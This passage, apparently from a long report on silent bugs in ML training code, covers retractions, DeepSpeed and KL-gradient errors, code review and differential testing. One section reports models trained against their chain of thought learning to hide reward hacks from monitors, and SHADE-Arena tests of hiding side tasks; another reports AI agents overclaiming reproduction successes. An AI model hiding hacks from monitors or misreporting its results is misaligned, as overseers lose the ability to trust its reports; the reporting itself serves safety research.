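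Baldridge and colleagues also read the 786 retracted papers they could obtain. The authors hadn't named their statistical software in 38% of them, and had mentioned shared code or another tool for reproducing the analysis in only 1%. If someone found an error in a popular statistics package, readers couldn't tell from more than a third of these papers whether it affected the results.

### Why few retractions don't mean few errors

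A coding error leads to a retraction only if someone finds it, tells the journal, and persuades the editors that the paper can't stand with a correction. As a formula:

share of papers retracted for a coding error = share with an error × share of those found × share of those reported × share of those retracted

Suppose 25% of papers contain a coding error, the rate that Brodeur and colleagues found in economics and political science. If people find a tenth of these errors and report half of what they find, and journals retract a fifth of the reported papers, then 0.25% of all papers are retracted for a coding error. The last three numbers are guesses, but any realistic values would make the retraction rate much lower than the error rate. The number of retractions that name a coding error is therefore a lower bound on the number of faulty papers. It can also rise because people check more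 carefully, even if authors make no more mistakes.

In computer science the bound is too low to be of almost any use. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (Shepperd and Yousefi, 2023) found 2,816 retracted papers in the Retraction Watch database. Across the large publishers it compared, about 0.08% of computer science papers had been retracted. Many of the retractions were for fake peer review or randomly generated text, and faulty analysis was a listed reason for only 1.0%. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one paper in 100,000 retracted for faulty analysis. That is about 30,000 times lower than the error rate in Brodeur and colleagues' sample of economics and political science papers, and greater care among computer scientists is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

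For 56% of the computer science papers, the public record also contained little or no explanation of why they were withdrawn, compared with 26% in other fields. An author who withdraws a paper because of a software bug can therefore look the same as one who cheated, which gives authors a reason to stay quiet about bugs.

### Papers that people keep citing

Readers may not learn that a paper has been retracted. Shepperd and Yousefi found that 76 of a sample of 120 retracted computer science papers were cited in a later year than their retraction, one of them 82 times. Some of those citations may be harmless, since a paper can be retracted for plagiarism even though its results are right, or cited as an example of a mistake.

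Readers can miss a retraction partly because a paper often has several copies online. The typical paper in the sample had three versions, and one had 18. The publisher can mark its own version as retracted, but copies on authors' websites and preprint servers may stay unmarked. For 22 of the 120 papers, Shepperd and Yousefi found no clearly marked version.

Telling authors directly doesn't help much either. Shepperd and Yousefi describe a study of 88 papers that had cited retracted work. The researchers emailed each paper's authors about it up to three times, and a year later nine of the 88 papers had a published notice. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a good announcement will correct the papers built on a training error, because those authors got a personal message about a specific retracted article, while most users of a training library can at best expect a line in its release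 notes.

Authors can publish corrections faster in alignment research than in medicine, because they can post a corrected preprint within days instead of waiting for a journal. But they have to choose to do so, and a reader who downloaded the first version may not see the second. Rerunning the work may also take less time than people fear. The SFT baseline in the LUFFY paper took only a day, although the RL stages that follow such a baseline take longer.

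A correction doesn't reach projects that keep using an old version of the software. Many projects pin their libraries, which means they install one exact version so that later changes can't alter their results. This is good practice for reproducing a paper, but it also preserves any error in that version. Someone who follows the original instructions will get the same wrong number and may take it as confirmation. In late 2026, people were still downloading DeepSpeed 0.15.1, which has none of the corrections in version 0.19.0.

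Trained models are the hardest to correct. Once training ends, the effect of an error is spread through billions of weights, and updating the library changes none of them. The developer has to train the model again and persuade people to switch. Others may already have trained the released model further or used its answers to train new models. Either can carry some of the effect into models whose developers never ran the faulty code. Machine learning has no routine form of recall, and nobody keeps a register of who has downloaded a model, so the developer cannot contact them all.

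### Notices that identify affected work

The Protein Data Bank comes closest to a working recall. Every structure has its own code, such as 1jsq for the first MsbA structure, so a curator can withdraw the right entry and a researcher can check whether a project relied on it. But someone still has to decide to act. According to Proteopedia, wrong structures usually stay in the archive for many years. In one case of apparent fraud, a university recommended retracting a structure in 2009, but *Nature* did not retract the paper until 2016.

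Other tools show readers the notice. PubMed, the main index of medical papers, displays a coloured banner above a retracted article. Zotero, a program researchers use to manage references, checks a user's library against Retraction Watch's database and flags retracted items. Either approach could work for models and software versions. For example, the sites that distribute them could show a warning on the download page.

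Climate scientists who work with a model called ICON have proposed describing bugs in climate models openly, which needs no central archive. For training libraries, much of the necessary information already exists but is scattered. DeepSpeed's public records, for example, list 0.18.6 as the first version with one of its gradient errors, while the conditions that triggered the error in the LUFFY baseline appear in the description of a code change. Few researchers would think to look there after finishing a paper.

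A useful notice would list these details together in terms users can check against their own records. For the LUFFY error, it could read: "You are affected if you trained with DeepSpeed between September 2024 and version 0.19.0, used ZeRO stage 1 or 2 with CPU offloading, and split each batch into more than one micro-batch. Only the first micro-batch counted. In one test, this lowered scores by about 5 points." An author who had kept the configuration file could decide within minutes whether to rerun the experiment. Readers of a paper like ReLIFT, whose exact baseline configuration is not public, would still have to ask the authors.

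## The same kind of error inside AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train their models with private code. If openness is what exposes errors, silent errors should be harder to find in these companies than in a library like TRL. In 2026 all three disclosed that during RL their code had mistakenly graded a model partly on its written reasoning, or chain of thought, which they all try to avoid.

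### Why developers avoid grading the reasoning

Suppose a model must fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. The model can't find the bug, so it writes in its reasoning that it will delete the failing test, and then does so. Getting the reward without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking, and anyone monitoring the reasoning can easily catch this case.

If the reward code also receives the reasoning and takes off points whenever the model mentions deleting a test, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving the test alone and failing the task, or by deleting the test without mentioning it. Training favours whatever raises the reward, so the model may keep cheating and stop mentioning it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* gives this danger as the reason for the company's policy against grading chains of thought.

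*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

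If there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 would be silent and 89 mentioned. If the number of hacks then grew in line with the signs of hacking, there would be 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Someone monitoring only the words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter.

In a comparable run after Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, although this compares only two small runs. The penalty also targeted hacking specifically, so a grader that merely receives the reasoning along with everything else might have a much weaker effect.

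### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) assesses the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to a small group of customers. Anthropic writes that it doesn't train against monitors that read the chain of thought, with two exceptions. Filters with access to the reasoning had screened some of the SFT data, and a technical error had passed chains of thought to the reward code in about 8% of RL episodes.

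The error affected only tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science and mathematics. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, so the error had existed for at least two months before Anthropic disclosed it.

Anthropic doesn't explain in its description of the error how it found the mistake or what it changed afterwards. It says it removed some of the text to protect intellectual property, so its technical employees, who can read the full version, may know more. Later figures suggest that something changed. According to a comment on Redwood Research's post about the error, discussed below, the problem affected 7.8% of episodes for the next model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities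 and safety published in May, puts the share at roughly 0.1% and again attributes the problem to technical errors.

Anthropic describes two layers of checks, one on the tasks and one on the model's behaviour. Before training, it examined the RL environments (sets of tasks with the code that scores them) for ways to cheat and for rewards that didn't match the instructions. During training, it monitored what the model did. A key part of this monitoring caught about 90% of realistic reward hacks when Anthropic tested it. But both checks could miss an error that sends the reward code text it shouldn't receive, because the tasks can still be sound and the model can still behave normally.

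A smaller incident preceded this one. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reported a separate error that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4.6 therefore had two errors with the same effect, and Anthropic reported the much rarer one first. Finding it apparently did not lead anyone to check the rest of the training run for other ways the reasoning could reach the reward code.

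Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, also counts a third case, Claude Opus 4, but attributes it to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training at all, which makes it hard to call an error. Anthropic's intention to avoid it was in writing by December 2025, when the company added a paragraph to its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought.

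### Whether the exposure did any harm

One reader argued in the comments that the error couldn't have mattered, because the reward in a computer task depends on whether the model completed the task, so the code would have ignored the reasoning even if it had access to it. Others replied that a model acting as grader would mark down an answer whose reasoning included a plan to cheat. Anthropic's account supports this reply for at least some of the episodes. Anthropic reports that the reasoning sometimes reached preference models, which score the quality of answers, and that this would have applied some supervision to the chains of thought.

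Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it's plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In cases with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error may have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than those earlier models, and one of them, Opus 4.6, had the same error.

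The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is slightly better evidence. The share of exposed episodes fell by a factor of nearly 80, yet the two models were about equally good at hiding side tasks. If exposure had a large and direct effect on that skill, the models should have differed. But they also differ in other ways, and Opus 4.8 could have inherited habits from older models. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview early on with transcripts from earlier models, and if it did the same with Opus 4.8, correcting the reward code would not have removed everything models had learned from the faulty code.

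### Redwood's audit of 100 samples

Redwood's main criticism is that the error was easy to find. Anyone who read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward code would probably have noticed the exposed reasoning. Redwood estimates that this would have taken a few hours when the error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It also estimates that a process for catching such faults fairly reliably before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. Another check it suggests is to change the reasoning and see whether the reward changes.

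The claim about sampling is easy to check. If a fraction f of episodes has the fault, the probability that n random episodes include none of them is

P(miss) = (1 − f)ⁿ

For the large error this is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0002. The table adds the smaller errors, including one at OpenAI that affected about 1.5% of the training episodes for one model:

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of including it |
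|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 22% | About 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 90% | About 3,000 |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 |

Redwood is therefore right about the error that affected Mythos Preview, and it admits that an audit would have had trouble finding the rarer error. The same audit would probably also have missed what remained in Opus 4.8.

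The calculation assumes the reader recognises the fault on sight. Redwood makes its claim only for a reader who knows the reasoning isn't supposed to be there, and it suspects that miscommunication about this may have been part of the problem. If an uninformed reader noticed only one exposed chain of thought in ten, the chance of missing the 8% error would rise from 0.02% to 45%.

Choosing samples more carefully can also help a small audit find errors. The large error was confined to a few kinds of task, so reading one or two episodes from every environment would have been more likely to find it than reading 100 drawn from the whole run. For the rare error, Redwood suggests looking more closely at especially influential parts of training, such as the end. If all the faulty episodes had been in the last 1% of the run, they would have made up 1% of the episodes there, and 100 samples from that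 part would have had a 63% chance of including at least one.

Redwood describes its own account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as "wild speculation". It also acknowledges that an audit is harder before the first large run, when nobody has a representative sample of the environments, although an audit could still have protected later models. Redwood doesn't consider the incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's case that its models are safe didn't rely much on readable reasoning. It praises Anthropic for disclosing the errors, since outsiders couldn't have criticised them otherwise.

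Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to Redwood publicly. But it had already conceded part of the criticism in April, when it wrote that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". It did not think the errors posed a significant risk in Mythos Preview.

### A search through old training runs

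OpenAI says it found its error by building an automated system to detect graded chains of thought and running it on past training runs. The system found the problem in runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the "Instant" models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear sign that these models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

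OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft a week before publication. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the company and wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its reward only in those episodes. Since the table puts the affected share at 1.5% of all episodes, this would happen in 15 of every million. The average reward and a general measure of how easy the reasoning is to monitor would hardly change, but the model could learn to leave out what its developers most wanted to know. The reviewer put the chance that the model had learned to hide something this serious at perhaps 3%.

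Whether 15 episodes in a million could have such an effect depends on how much RL OpenAI did, which the company treats as a trade secret. Redwood points out that even a tiny fraction of a very large run might be more training than academic experiments on the subject have used. OpenAI ran its own experiments, in which similar or greater pressure left the reasoning largely intact, but these tested other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

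### What private code loses and gains

Outsiders can't check training code that a company keeps private. Limozin could trace and correct the DeepSpeed error because the code was public. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this for its reward code, and Redwood could only recommend an audit that Anthropic would have to carry out. Redwood's review of OpenAI's draft led to the publication of some missing facts that the reviewer had struggled to judge key claims without. But Redwood concluded that the published evidence would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

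Outsiders also learn only about the errors that a company finds and decides to publish. They can't easily tell a company that has never looked for this mistake from one that has never made it. The known cases therefore don't show whether open or private code has more silent errors, or which kind keeps them longer. Anthropic's error lasted at least two months, compared with 19 for DeepSpeed's, but nobody has published when Anthropic's error entered the code.

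A single owner has the authority to fix every copy of the code, whereas open-source developers had to repair the averaging error in gradient accumulation separately in each library. Anthropic reduced the share of affected episodes from 7.8% to 0.1% between one model and the next. A company can also keep records of its runs and go back through them, as OpenAI did, to name the models that an error affected, but no one could draw up such a list for TRL or DeepSpeed.

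A company can have this authority and still not use it well. Redwood guesses that environments at Anthropic were built separately by many teams, any of which could have made the same mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the environments. That would resemble open-source projects copying each other's code, except that someone at Anthropic could have ordered a check of every environment after the first incident.

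Companies could get some of the benefit of outside readers without publishing their code. Anthropic already plans to let some external reviewers read the text it removed from its risk report. It could also let them sample a few hundred episodes at random and see exactly what input the reward code received.

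## What reading the code catches

Most large software projects use code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before it is accepted. Code review takes little computing time and can reveal an error before anyone trains a model with the faulty code. But research suggests that most of what reviewers report would not affect a training run, and that finding a subtle error depends on how well the reviewer understands what the code is meant to calculate.

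### What reviewers report

The most laborious method of reading code gets the best results. Michael Fagan of IBM described it in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). About four people study the code separately, then meet while one of them paraphrases it aloud, line by line. They record errors and leave the repairs to the programmer who wrote the code. In a program of about 4,400 lines that two programmers wrote for the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code found 82% of the known errors. In a separate comparison, inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code that had gone through a less formal walk-through.

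The 82% figure excludes errors that nobody ever found, so it probably overstates how well inspection works on silent errors. Inspection is also slow. At 100 lines an hour, a team of four would spend 400 person-hours inspecting a 10,000-line trainer, not counting preparation, and would then have to inspect each later change.

Modern code review is lighter, with one or two colleagues reading a change on their own screens and writing comments. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified the findings from nine reviews in companies and 23 by students. About 75% of the defects were problems such as unclear names and poor structure, which made the code harder to maintain but did not affect what the program visibly did.

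Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found a similar pattern at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. The programmers they surveyed said they reviewed code mainly to find defects. But when Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 review comments, only about 14% concerned defects, and most of those were small slips in logic. Reviewers found it hardest to understand the change and the reasons for it.

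These percentages cover only the comments reviewers wrote, so they don't measure the share of serious errors that reviewers missed. A reviewer who makes ten comments about names and one about a missing minus sign has done a good job. But the difficulty Bacchelli and Bird describe matters a great deal for training code, because a line can look reasonable to any programmer and still be mathematically wrong.

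### A good estimate with the wrong gradient

For example, Tang and Munos (2025) worked out the gradient that GRPO's KL penalty should have and compared it with what open projects computed. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, they concluded that the usual code was wrong and named TRL and Open Instruct, another open training project, as possibly affected. The GRPO paper's pseudocode had the same mistake.

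For one token, the penalty is meant to reduce

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π is the model in training, π_ref the reference model, and the sum runs over every token y that the model could write next. Libraries usually estimate this sum from the one token that the model did write. With u = π_ref(y)/π(y), there are three common estimates:

| Name | Estimate | Correct on average? | Average gradient if used as a loss |
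|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log u | Yes | Zero |
| k2 | ½(log u)² | No, but close when the two models are similar | Correct |
| k3 | u − log u − 1 | Yes | The gradient of KL(π_ref, π), with the two models swapped |

GRPO uses k3 because it varies less than k1 from token to token. It seems natural that a correct estimate of the penalty should have a correct gradient. To see why it doesn't, write k(y) for any estimate that is correct on average and apply the product rule:

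∇KL = ∇ Σ π(y) k(y) = Σ π(y) ∇k(y) + Σ k(y) ∇π(y)

Changing the weights changes the estimate for each token, which gives the first sum, and how often the model writes each token, which gives the second. But PyTorch receives tokens the model has already written and treats them as fixed, so it calculates only the first sum.

For k1, ∇k(y) is ∇π(y)/π(y), and the first sum becomes

Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

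because probabilities always add up to 1. A penalty that uses k1 as a loss therefore adds noise to training but on average doesn't hold the model back at all. For k3, the extra term u contributes

Σ π(y) ∇u = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y)

which is the gradient of KL(π_ref, π). This still pulls the model towards the reference model, but with the wrong strength. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B, and take the gradient with respect to the log-odds of A:

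| Probability of A in the reference model | Probability of A in the trained model | Correct gradient | Gradient from k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.15 | 0.49 |

The error hardly matters when the models are similar. The pull is twice as strong as it should be in the second row and less than half as strong in the third.

A careful programmer could compare this code with the GRPO paper and find that they agree. The logged penalty would look right too, because k3 estimates its value well. To find the error, a reader has to derive what the optimizer does with the estimate. Zang makes a related point in an undated note on GRPO, warning that the penalty can't simply be moved from the reward to the loss.

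Tang and Munos also found an error in how libraries treat whole answers. Each token affects which tokens come later, and therefore their penalties. Code that handles each token's penalty separately leaves out this effect, even if it uses the correct gradient for each token.

Expert readers can still miss errors they aren't looking for. Liu and colleagues found the mistaken division by answer length by closely comparing published formulas with code, but Tang and Munos list Liu's paper among those that borrowed the faulty penalty.

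### What the error did and who has changed the code

Tang and Munos call the usual code a bug. Another group noticed the swapped models at about the same time but treated the swap as a design question. Tang and Munos have the better case, since the GRPO paper gives the penalty as KL(π, π_ref). Developers who prefer the other divergence should state that they are using it.

Their experiments show that the harm depends on how far the model moves. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, the correct gradient and the k3 gradient led to similar rewards at similar distances from the reference model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that was very different from it at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence between the two models, while the k3 gradient reduced it only a little.

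*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of the penalty on two models. An older method subtracts the estimate from the reward instead of adding it to the loss, and this gives the correct gradient for k1.

| Estimate | Place | Correct gradient? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | No | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
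| k3 | Loss | No | Stable |

Of the three versions with a wrong gradient, only k3 in the loss trained stably. GRPO made this version popular, and its error is the most likely to go unnoticed in wide use. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, moving from k3 in the loss to k1 in the reward gave a Qwen model average relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside its training. For a Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%.

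The wrong gradient may not explain the whole difference in scores. Scores generally rose when Shah and colleagues weakened the penalty, and on a programming task the model did best with no penalty. The correct version may have scored higher partly because it restrained the model less. Shah and colleagues measured how far the models had moved, but say that this distance doesn't directly explain the difference in scores.

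Library developers have mostly responded by offering options. According to Shah and colleagues, users of verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL can select k1 in the reward, while the developers of Prime-RL seem to have removed the penalty from the loss. At about the same time, TRL's developers added DeepSeek's correction, which multiplies k3 by the importance ratio w. The correction supplies the missing second sum for each token if the code also differentiates w. A contributor later found the mistake with whole-answer ratios in this correction. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another repair, which reports the value of k3 but trains with the gradient of k2. This repair is exact only if the current version of the model wrote the answers.

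An option helps only users who know they need it. In November 2026, Verma still wrote that nearly every GRPO implementation gets this gradient wrong, and advised users to put the penalty in the reward until libraries adopt the correction. Verma gives no count of the affected implementations, and the options in verl and OpenRLHF suggest that many users could already avoid the error by changing their settings.

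### Paying people to look for errors

Few people have both the knowledge to do such a derivation and a reason to spend a week on somebody else's code. One remedy is to pay people who have the knowledge. In February 2024, Malte Elson of the University of Bern and Ruben Arslan of the University of Leipzig started ERROR, which pays reviewers to look for mistakes in published papers. According to Horizons' *PEER REVIEW* (2024), the programme began with 250,000 Swiss francs. Authors get 250 francs for taking part, and a reviewer who finds a mistake gets between 250 and 2,000.

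The organisers planned to cover more than a hundred articles in four years, Pesquisa FAPESP reports. That would come to at most 2,500 francs per article, which is cheap compared with most research. Recruiting authors and reviewers was a bigger obstacle than money. Dementia Researcher's *cash for catching scientific errors* reports that at an early stage only 17 authors had agreed, out of 134 selected papers. Some no longer had their data or couldn't legally share it. Suitable reviewers were also scarce, because a reviewer may need to know more about the methods than the authors do.

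The reviews have found both small and large mistakes. Russell Poldrack of Stanford University checked a literature review by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel and found a coding mistake in one figure, some overlooked papers and some wrongly copied values, none of which affected the results. Poldrack had checked only a tenth of the papers that Wessel covered, so Wessel's trainees rechecked them all. According to The Transmitter's *bounty hunting for blunders*, they found more mistakes but also made new ones. ERROR (2025) reported a major error affecting a core conclusion of a 2018 paper on racial bias and the use of lethal force by police, and recommended a correction. The reviewer, Will Lowe, had reproduced the analysis as well as reading it.

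The 17 papers are a poor basis for estimating an error rate, because authors who doubt their own work have good reason to refuse to take part. A similar programme for training libraries would avoid this problem, since anyone may read the code of TRL or DeepSpeed without asking. It would still need people like Tang and Munos, and a rule for what counts as a mistake. People can disagree about that even when they agree on the mathematics, as the case of the KL penalty shows.

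### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read far more code than people can, and recent ones are good at finding mistakes. Maintainers still need to know how many of the models' bug reports are right.

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. It flagged an average of 5.9 mistakes per NeurIPS 2025 paper. Experts checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, so about 17% were false alarms. Most of the mistakes were minor.

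A larger share of the same reviewer's reports would probably be false alarms on a well-tested library, because there are fewer errors to find. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes contain a silent error, and a model catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the sound changes. It would produce about 59 reports, and only 9 would be right. A maintainer therefore can't use the near-perfect detection rate that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured on policy papers to decide how much time to spend on a report.

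False alarms often come from misunderstanding what a function should do. Zhang and colleagues' tool for finding old bugs in PyTorch started from a real bug in multiplication, where swapping the two inputs changed the result. It then wrote the same test for a function that returns the remainder of a division. Swapping those inputs should change the result, since 7 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 and 3 divided by 7 leaves 3. A second stage, in which a model checked the assumptions behind each test, removed this false alarm.

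A language model can also run the code it reads. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and asked them to reproduce one central result from each. Another model checked the logs, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders' verdicts. The agents reproduced 73 results in 400 attempts, at an average cost of about $12 each. The best agent succeeded with 41% of the papers whose authors had released everything needed. When the authors had released no code and the agents had to write it, the best rate was 15%. The tests left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so these figures don't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

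Some agents repaired the code they were given. One rebuilt a package that wouldn't install and, when the authors' scoring program ran out of memory, rewrote it and checked the new version against the old. But in nine attempts the agent repeated a number that came with the authors' files. At least 55 of the 128 successes the agents claimed, or 43%, were wrong. One agent claimed 43 successes but had 10.

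Even a real success may not reveal a silent error. In at least 58 of the 73 successful attempts, the agent ran the authors' own main program. If that program contained an error like the one in DeepSpeed, the agent would have reproduced the faulty score and counted it as a success. Reimplementing the method from the paper is a better test, but when the result differs, someone has to work out whether the agent or the paper is wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't do this for 76 attempts that followed the method faithfully but missed the published number. The organisers of a similar challenge with papers from another conference, ICML, rechecked every supposed refutation themselves.

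### Proofs and specifications

A mathematical proof avoids false alarms of this kind. In formal verification, someone writes a specification of exactly what a program should do, then proves that the program does it for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker tests each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again.

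Formal verification used to be slow. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic described a much faster approach in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Working with the company Theorem, it had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, after Claude fixed bugs in some of them. In an earlier project, *lf-lean*, Theorem translated proofs between two formal languages and reported that this was 350 times faster than manual verification.

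These properties are much weaker than the correctness of a training step. One of the October proofs shows that certain programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. None of the errors in the DeepSpeed baseline, the averaging code or the KL penalty caused a crash, so such a proof could hold for a library that contains all three.

A proof also can't show that the specification is right. Suppose a developer copies the GRPO formula, which includes k3 in the loss, into the specification and proves that the code calculates k3 and its derivative exactly. The proof would be valid, but the penalty would still have the wrong gradient. To catch the error, the developer would have to specify that the average update must equal the gradient of KL(π, π_ref), which requires the same insight that Tang and Munos had.

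For other errors, a useful specification is easy to write. A developer could require that splitting a batch into micro-batches never changes the gradient by more than rounding error, however the batch is split. Code with either the averaging error or the DeepSpeed error would have broken this rule, and anyone who knew what gradient accumulation is for could have written the rule without suspecting either mistake. Proving that code running on many processors at once follows the rule would be much harder, but developers can also check it with an ordinary test.

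### More code to read

AI also adds to reviewers' work. Theorem Labs points out that people can review only so much code, while models keep producing more. If the number of proposed changes to a library doubles and its maintainers have the same hours, they must halve the time they spend on each change or let the queue grow. Halving the time is tempting, but it leaves less time to understand each change, and understanding was already the hardest part of review at Microsoft.

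Reports of errors also take time to check. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that the computer scientist Donald Knuth, known for paying readers who find mistakes in his books, had temporarily stopped accepting reports because readers with language models were producing them faster than he could check them. A maintainer in the same position may start to ignore reports, including correct ones like Atry's about the averaging error.

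AI reviewers can take over some of this reading, but they may miss the same errors as the models that wrote the code. In one study that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, AI reviewers gave AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8. Training libraries are at particular risk because much public GRPO code uses k3 in the loss. A model that learned from this code could write the same line in a new library, and a second model could approve it because it looks like the other versions.

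## What comparing runs catches

A developer usually can't say what score a training run should reach, but can often say that two runs should give the same result. In differential testing, the tester therefore gives two implementations the same input and examines any difference between their outputs. If one library calculates a gradient of 0.31 and another calculates 0.42 from the same weights and examples, the tester knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing the correct value. The comparison of nine seismic packages and the check of the repaired SFT baseline against verl both used this method.

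If two implementations give different results, the tester still has to find out which one is wrong. Both may also contain the same mistake, in which case their results can agree. Errors are easier to detect after a single training step than at the end of training. If both implementations start from the same weights and use the same examples, rounding is almost the only harmless reason for their results to differ after one step. The final scores of two complete runs also differ by chance, which can hide an error.

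Two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which its parts are added. Processors that share a sum add the parts in a different order from a single processor. For example, the number format bfloat16 has nothing between 256 and 258, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258.

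### Many processors against one

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, used differential testing on Megatron-LM, which splits a model over many processors. Code for one processor is much simpler, so they treated it as the trusted reference. Their tool, TTrace, gives both versions the same starting weights and data and runs one training step in each. It records what goes into and comes out of each part of the model, along with the gradients and the updated weights. The developer marks how the processors divide each array of numbers, so that TTrace can reassemble the pieces before comparing them. The relative difference between a reference array A and a reassembled array B is

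‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries.

It is hard to decide how much of a difference rounding can explain. A fixed limit doesn't work, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer and different parts of a model use different precision. TTrace therefore runs the reference twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as one rounding error. It sets its tolerance from the gap between these two runs at each layer, which shows how far a harmless difference can grow by that point. Suppose the two reference runs differ by 0.8% at layer 40. A 1% difference between the distributed run and the reference can reasonably be explained by rounding, but a 40% difference means something else is wrong.

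Real errors were easy to distinguish from rounding in the cases Jiang and colleagues plotted. With 128 layers, rounding differences stayed near the size of a single rounding error, while two known bugs caused differences about 100 times as large. To find the faulty part, TTrace can also give each part the same fresh input in both versions, so that a mistake in the first layer doesn't make all the later layers look wrong.

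TTrace caught all 11 of the known silent errors that the team had reproduced from Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine, a related NVIDIA library. Two of these scaled the loss wrongly when several processors shared the work, much like the averaging error. When the team tried many combinations of settings on the latest releases, TTrace found three more errors, which NVIDIA confirmed.

One of the known errors made the program look up the wrong entries in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. TTrace found it in 54 seconds, whereas someone watching the loss would have needed 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to see a difference of 3%.

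TTrace caught all 11 errors in the test, but it may miss other silent errors, because the team could only reproduce ones that somebody had already found and explained. The reference also has to fit on one processor, so developers may have to test a smaller model than the one they plan to train. The published version works only with the two NVIDIA libraries, so it could not have tested DeepSpeed without further work.

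### Where the reference comes from

A single-processor run of the same library shares much of its code with the run under test, so both can contain the same errors. Wen and colleagues, who found 61 problems in training frameworks at Amazon, avoided this by using references that didn't come from the code under test. For one training step, they compared each group of gradients with those from the model's own published implementation, running at higher precision on an ordinary processor. They also recalculated the loss as an average over all the tokens the model was meant to learn from, which directly tests for the averaging error. Another check recalculates the optimizer's update from the gradients. It would catch the DeepSpeed error only if it read the gradients before DeepSpeed dropped them.

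Checks that compared one part of training with a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Checks on whole runs were the first to find 21 problems, but only one of those was silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the whole-run checks.

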